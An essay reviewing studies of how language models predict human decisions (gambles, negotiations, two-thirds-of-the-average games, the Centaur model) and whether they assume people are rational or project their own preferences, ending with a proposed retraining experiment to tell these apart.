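A language model can make choices and also predict other people's, so researchers can compare the two without looking inside the network. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, compared them using 9,831 pairs of gambles. A simple pair would be a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. In an earlier study, at least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. The researchers asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which gamble a person would choose. They also asked every model except Claude what share of people would choose each gamble and which one the model itself would choose. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

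After reasoning step by step, GPT-4o made predictions that had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value (a gamble's average payoff) and 0.61 with people's choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The reported errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value about 97% of the time, while people favoured it in about 74% of the pairs. (The 0.61 and the 0.48 aren't directly comparable, because the first uses the proportion of people who chose each gamble and the second seems to use a single human answer per pair.)

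When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions matched neither expected value (0.28) nor people (0.48) very well. GPT-4 Turbo, also answering immediately, seemed to weigh payoffs by their probabilities most of the time but sometimes ignore the probabilities. So the near-perfect rationality appeared only when the models reasoned before answering. This isn't surprising, because the obvious way to reason about two gambles is to calculate their expected values, which gives an answer directly.

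The wording of the question also matters because it specified that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". GPT-4o may therefore partly have been working out what someone with that goal should do. Asking for the share of people who would take each gamble lowered the correlation with expected value to 0.85, but did not raise the correlation with people's choices.

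Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 47 choices involving sweets or electric shocks from Jern and colleagues' experiment. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated less with the best rational model's (0.74) than with people's, so GPT-4o seems to have shared some of the ways in which people depart from that model.

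Liu and colleagues conclude that language models' predictions reflect people's expectation that others will act rationally, rather than how people actually behave. This could explain why simulated people seem believable to readers who also overestimate how rational people are. The researchers suggest that the models' training text is partly responsible, because editing removes errors from published text.

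### A shared expectation or self-projection

The results for sweets support this conclusion less than they seem to, because a model can rank the choices as people do just by predicting that people will take what they like. Someone can expect a friend to know which sweet she prefers and still expect her to pay too much for a lottery ticket.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody collected human predictions about gambles to compare with the models'. In Faro and Rottenstreich's studies, people expected others to avoid or seek risk in the usual pattern, but less strongly. GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning left almost no room for this pattern. Models may therefore predict more rational choices than people do, at least in gambles.

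A bigger problem is that the models' own choices were nearly rational too. When GPT-4o chose for itself after reasoning, its choices had a correlation with expected value of 0.90 in the paper's text and 0.93 in its appendix. A model would therefore predict the gamble with the higher expected value whether its predictions were based on rationality or on its own choices. The same problem arises in the parcel example when the observer and the neighbour both have sound knees, because both procedures predict the hill.

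In one of their additional tests, which helps a little, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of men and women of different ages, and then of monkeys.

| Target of the prediction | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women aged 18 to 85 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Monkeys | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The choices GPT-4o attributed to monkeys thus resembled real people's choices more than those it attributed to people did. Random mistakes could not have produced this result, because they would have lowered both correlations. GPT-4o must have tended to depart from expected value where people do, which means it could produce some human-like choices even though it did not attribute them to people.

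This suggests that the assumption of rationality is adjustable and that its default for people is too high. It also counts against the simplest kind of projection, in which a model predicts that every target will choose as the model itself would. A simulation theorist could reply that GPT-4o adjusted for the difference between itself and a monkey, but changing how the simulated animal decides would require some knowledge of how monkeys choose. The evidence comes from one model, though, and the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o answered immediately (0.48 for monkeys, and 0.50 to 0.53 for people). Future tests could use targets between the two, such as a bored participant in an online study.

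### Reading a negotiation with a stake in it

Another way to look for projection is to change what the model itself stands to gain. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each negotiator had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the 160 transcripts to a model that had taken no part in the negotiations but had a table of its own. This reader had to work out which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators, whom the study calls the partner. The researchers changed only the reader's table between readings of the same transcript.

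| Reader's own payoffs | Correct about the partner's top priority |
|---|---|
| Same as the partner's | 66.6% |
| Opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
| Baseline | 53.8% |

Guessing would give 20%. The difference between matching and opposed payoffs was 15.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.9 to 19.1. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

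A small amount of projection could produce an error of this size. A reader that answered with its own top priority for 15% of the transcripts, and judged the rest with 61% accuracy, would score about 67% with matching payoffs and 52% with opposed ones. The baseline is probably close to the opposed condition because the two negotiators always had different top priorities. If the baseline reader had the other negotiator's table, as the design suggests, projecting it onto the partner would have given the wrong answer there too.

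Li and colleagues call the effect egocentric projection, but it could be simple anchoring. The prompt contained a table of numbers for five issues, and the reader had to produce numbers for the same five issues. Its answers might have drifted towards the numbers in the table, regardless of whose they were. The comparison with tone and seniority doesn't rule this out, because those changes left the numbers in the prompt the same. The study needed a condition in which the reader saw the same table but was told it belonged to a company outside the negotiation. If the answers had shifted just as much, the effect would not have depended on whose numbers they were.

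For now, anchoring is the simpler explanation. Even if the effect is egocentric, it is not evidence that the model reused its own decision process, because the model had no decision to make. It had only a table, whereas buyers who underestimated what a mug was worth to its owner had their own feelings about the mug.

In a related test, each negotiator had to say what its partner believed about the negotiator's own priorities. The answers matched what the partner had reported 72.5% of the time, although the partners' beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that models track the conversation better than they track the participants' mental states. But the same model answered for both sides, so it could have predicted the partner's answer by reading the transcript from the partner's side and reporting its own conclusion. Simulation should work best when the observer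 and the target are the same system, as they were here.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Games in which players have to predict each other can test a language model without giving it stated payoffs to copy. In one, often called a beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Continuing in this way leads to 0, which perfectly rational players would choose if they knew everyone else was perfectly rational. Most people stop after a step or two, so a player's guess shows how far the player expects the others to reason.

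Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models from 2024 play against groups of people described to them. The models generally changed their guesses to suit the opponents, but all except Llama tended to guess lower than human players do. The researchers conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. For the later journal version, they used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. These models also overestimated their opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they played "too smart".

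Liu and colleagues found the same error in a different task. It is just as ambiguous here, because a model that can reason its way to a low number might be assuming either that people are rational or that they reason as it does.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) came closer to separating these possibilities by changing only the kind of opponent. Each of 28 models played 50 times against humans, 50 against other AI models and 50 against AI models "like you". For 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against models like themselves. If these models had attributed their own reasoning to everyone, they would have guessed 0 against humans too.

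Their guesses against humans were also sensible. A guess of 20 is the best reply to an average of 30, and Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which students in groups of 18 averaged 29. So models don't always overestimate people in this game. Kim's prompt described the opponents only as human and encouraged the models to think at length, which may have helped. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the seven models that did not show the pattern, guessed 0 against everyone. Projection would produce this result, but so would memorising the textbook solution.

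Kim treats the difference between opponents as a sign of self-awareness. But the models may just have learned from descriptions of the game that people guess well above 0 and that ideally rational players guess 0. If so, they predicted humans from stored knowledge about humans, as a theory-theorist would expect. The words "like you" made little difference when the opponents were AI models, since 12 of the 21 models already had a median guess of 0 against any AI.

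Models from 2026 have also played the game. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against records of human games. The most successful models won 17% of their sessions. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people they had to beat, since each player in a group of ten equally good players would win about 10% of the time.

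### What newer models choose for themselves

Much of the work on newer models concerns their own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble had a higher expected value than the safe option, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), turning on step-by-step reasoning makes models much more sensitive to small differences in expected value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that larger models generally behave more rationally. So, at least for gambles, a newer model that projects its own choices onto people would still make much the same predictions as one that assumes people are rational.

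Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a more complicated pattern with questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. In one pair of questions, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between $500 more for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

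Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six preference questions as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. The working paper dates from January 2026, but the models are much older.

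Bini and colleagues' preference questions could help distinguish between the two explanations of Liu and colleagues' results. A model that answers with a human bias should predict the same bias in other people if it projects its own answers onto them, but not if it assumes that they are rational. Bini and colleagues measured only the models' own answers. Researchers who asked models to predict other people's answers would need to rewrite the questions, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the originals and of how people usually answer them.

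In some areas, a model's own preferences predict people's preferences well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

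A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by choosing the more popular option. Suppose 70% of people prefer one life to another. A model that picks the more popular life will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Still, this agreement means that a model could often predict people correctly by projecting its own preferences onto them, so accurate predictions would not show whether it had done so.

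What a model infers about people can also influence its own choices. In one study in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. People might have done this only because 28 is more than 26, but ChatGPT-4o inferred every time that they preferred that currency. The models then strongly favoured safe options in the same currency. So if a model's choices match its predictions about people, the choices may have come from the predictions.

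### Training on decisions instead of writing

If language models expect people to be more rational than they are because people write about decisions more sensibly than they make them, training on actual decisions should improve the models' predictions, and for gambles it does. Liu and colleagues note that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had already trained a language model on the same set of gambles in 2023, and that it matched people's choices about as well as other machine-learning models designed to predict such choices.

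In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

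Huang and colleagues' benchmark shows the effect of such training. In one game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earning money for each one but losing everything if one of the opened boxes contains a bomb. Opening *k* boxes pays *k* × (1 − *k*/100) on average, which is highest at 50. Eight of the nine commercial models had exactly the same error when they played in place of people, presumably because each of them always opened 50 boxes. Centaur's answers were distributed much more like people's, with an error of 5.6 compared with 17.7 for those eight models.

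Across nine tasks, Centaur's answers varied 93% as much as people's, while those of the leading general models varied only 53% to 70% as much. Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at reproducing the distribution of human answers, but 18th at predicting individuals. This is partly because a model that always gives the most popular answer will be right about more individuals than one that gives varied answers in realistic proportions, even though the people it simulates will all behave alike.

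Huang and colleagues also asked the models to state the distribution of human answers directly, instead of answering many times as if they were people. Most general models were much more accurate this way. In the economic games, the error of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 24.9 to 6.5, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Centaur's error rose from 16.9 to 32.3, and it came last overall.

The general models therefore have knowledge of how people vary that doesn't show up when they play the games themselves. If they predicted people only by simulating their own choices, they should have been no more accurate at describing a population than at playing the games as its members. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that always gives its single most likely answer will show little variety even if it has learned the proportions. But it still favours stored knowledge over reuse of the models'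 own decision-making. Centaur seems to be the opposite, since it can behave like a typical range of participants but can't report what that range is.

Critics dispute that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without modelling cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could in principle fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't by comparing only their outputs.

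Both are right that accurate predictions don't show how Centaur makes them, but the objection matters less if the aim is to learn how training on decisions changes a predictor. Huang and colleagues trained two other models on about 650,000 examples, mostly from games and surveys, and found the same imbalance. Errors in predicting the distribution of answers fell by 46% to 63%, but predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. A model trained on records of decisions seems to learn how people differ more readily than it learns what a particular person will do.

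### Giving a model a preference that people lack

To tell whether a model projects its own preferences onto people or assumes that they are rational, researchers need a model whose own choices are neither rational nor typical of people. They could train one to prefer an arbitrary feature, such as payment on a Tuesday, even when that costs it a few dollars. They could then ask it to predict the choices of people whose earlier choices show that they don't care about the day.

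| Option | Expected value | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of $40, paid on a Friday | $32 | Someone who maximises expected value |
| A certain $30, paid on a Friday | $30 | Most people, who avoid risk when a gain is likely |
| A certain $29, paid on a Tuesday | $29 | The retrained model |

A model that assumes rationality should predict that a person will choose the 80% chance of $40. One that draws on knowledge of how people choose should predict the certain $30, and one that projects its own preference should predict the Tuesday payment. The researchers would first have to confirm with real participants that most people take the $30.

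A model may project only part of its own preference onto other people, so the change in its predictions is more informative than any single answer. Suppose training raises the model's own choice of the Tuesday option from 0% to 90%, and the share of people it expects to choose that option from 0% to 18%. A fifth of the new preference has then carried over to its predictions. Unlike the reader in the negotiation study, the model has no table of numbers to anchor on, because the preference is in its weights and not in the prompt.

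The training might also have taught the model to mention Tuesdays more often, whatever the question. To check for this, the researchers could train a second copy, with the same number of examples, to predict that one named woman prefers Tuesday payments. If that copy starts predicting that everyone else does too, the carryover comes from the effects of training spreading too widely, not from the model reusing its own decisions.

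Varying what the model knows about the target would help identify the kind of egocentric error. A model that uses its own preference as a default, or as evidence about other people, should stop projecting it after seeing 20 choices by someone who ignores the day. If the preference instead biases the prediction directly, some error should remain, and it should be larger when the model has to answer immediately, as it was for the students who had three seconds to judge Tom's message.

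If the new preference did not carry over to the model's predictions, the result would be harder to interpret. Retraining might change only the last stage of the network, which turns an assessment of the options into an answer, and not an earlier stage used for both choices and predictions. In the chess network Maia-2, retraining only the last layer turned most of a beginner's blunders into good moves. Researchers would therefore need to find where in the network the new preference takes effect before concluding that the model predicts people by a different process from the one it uses to make its own choices.
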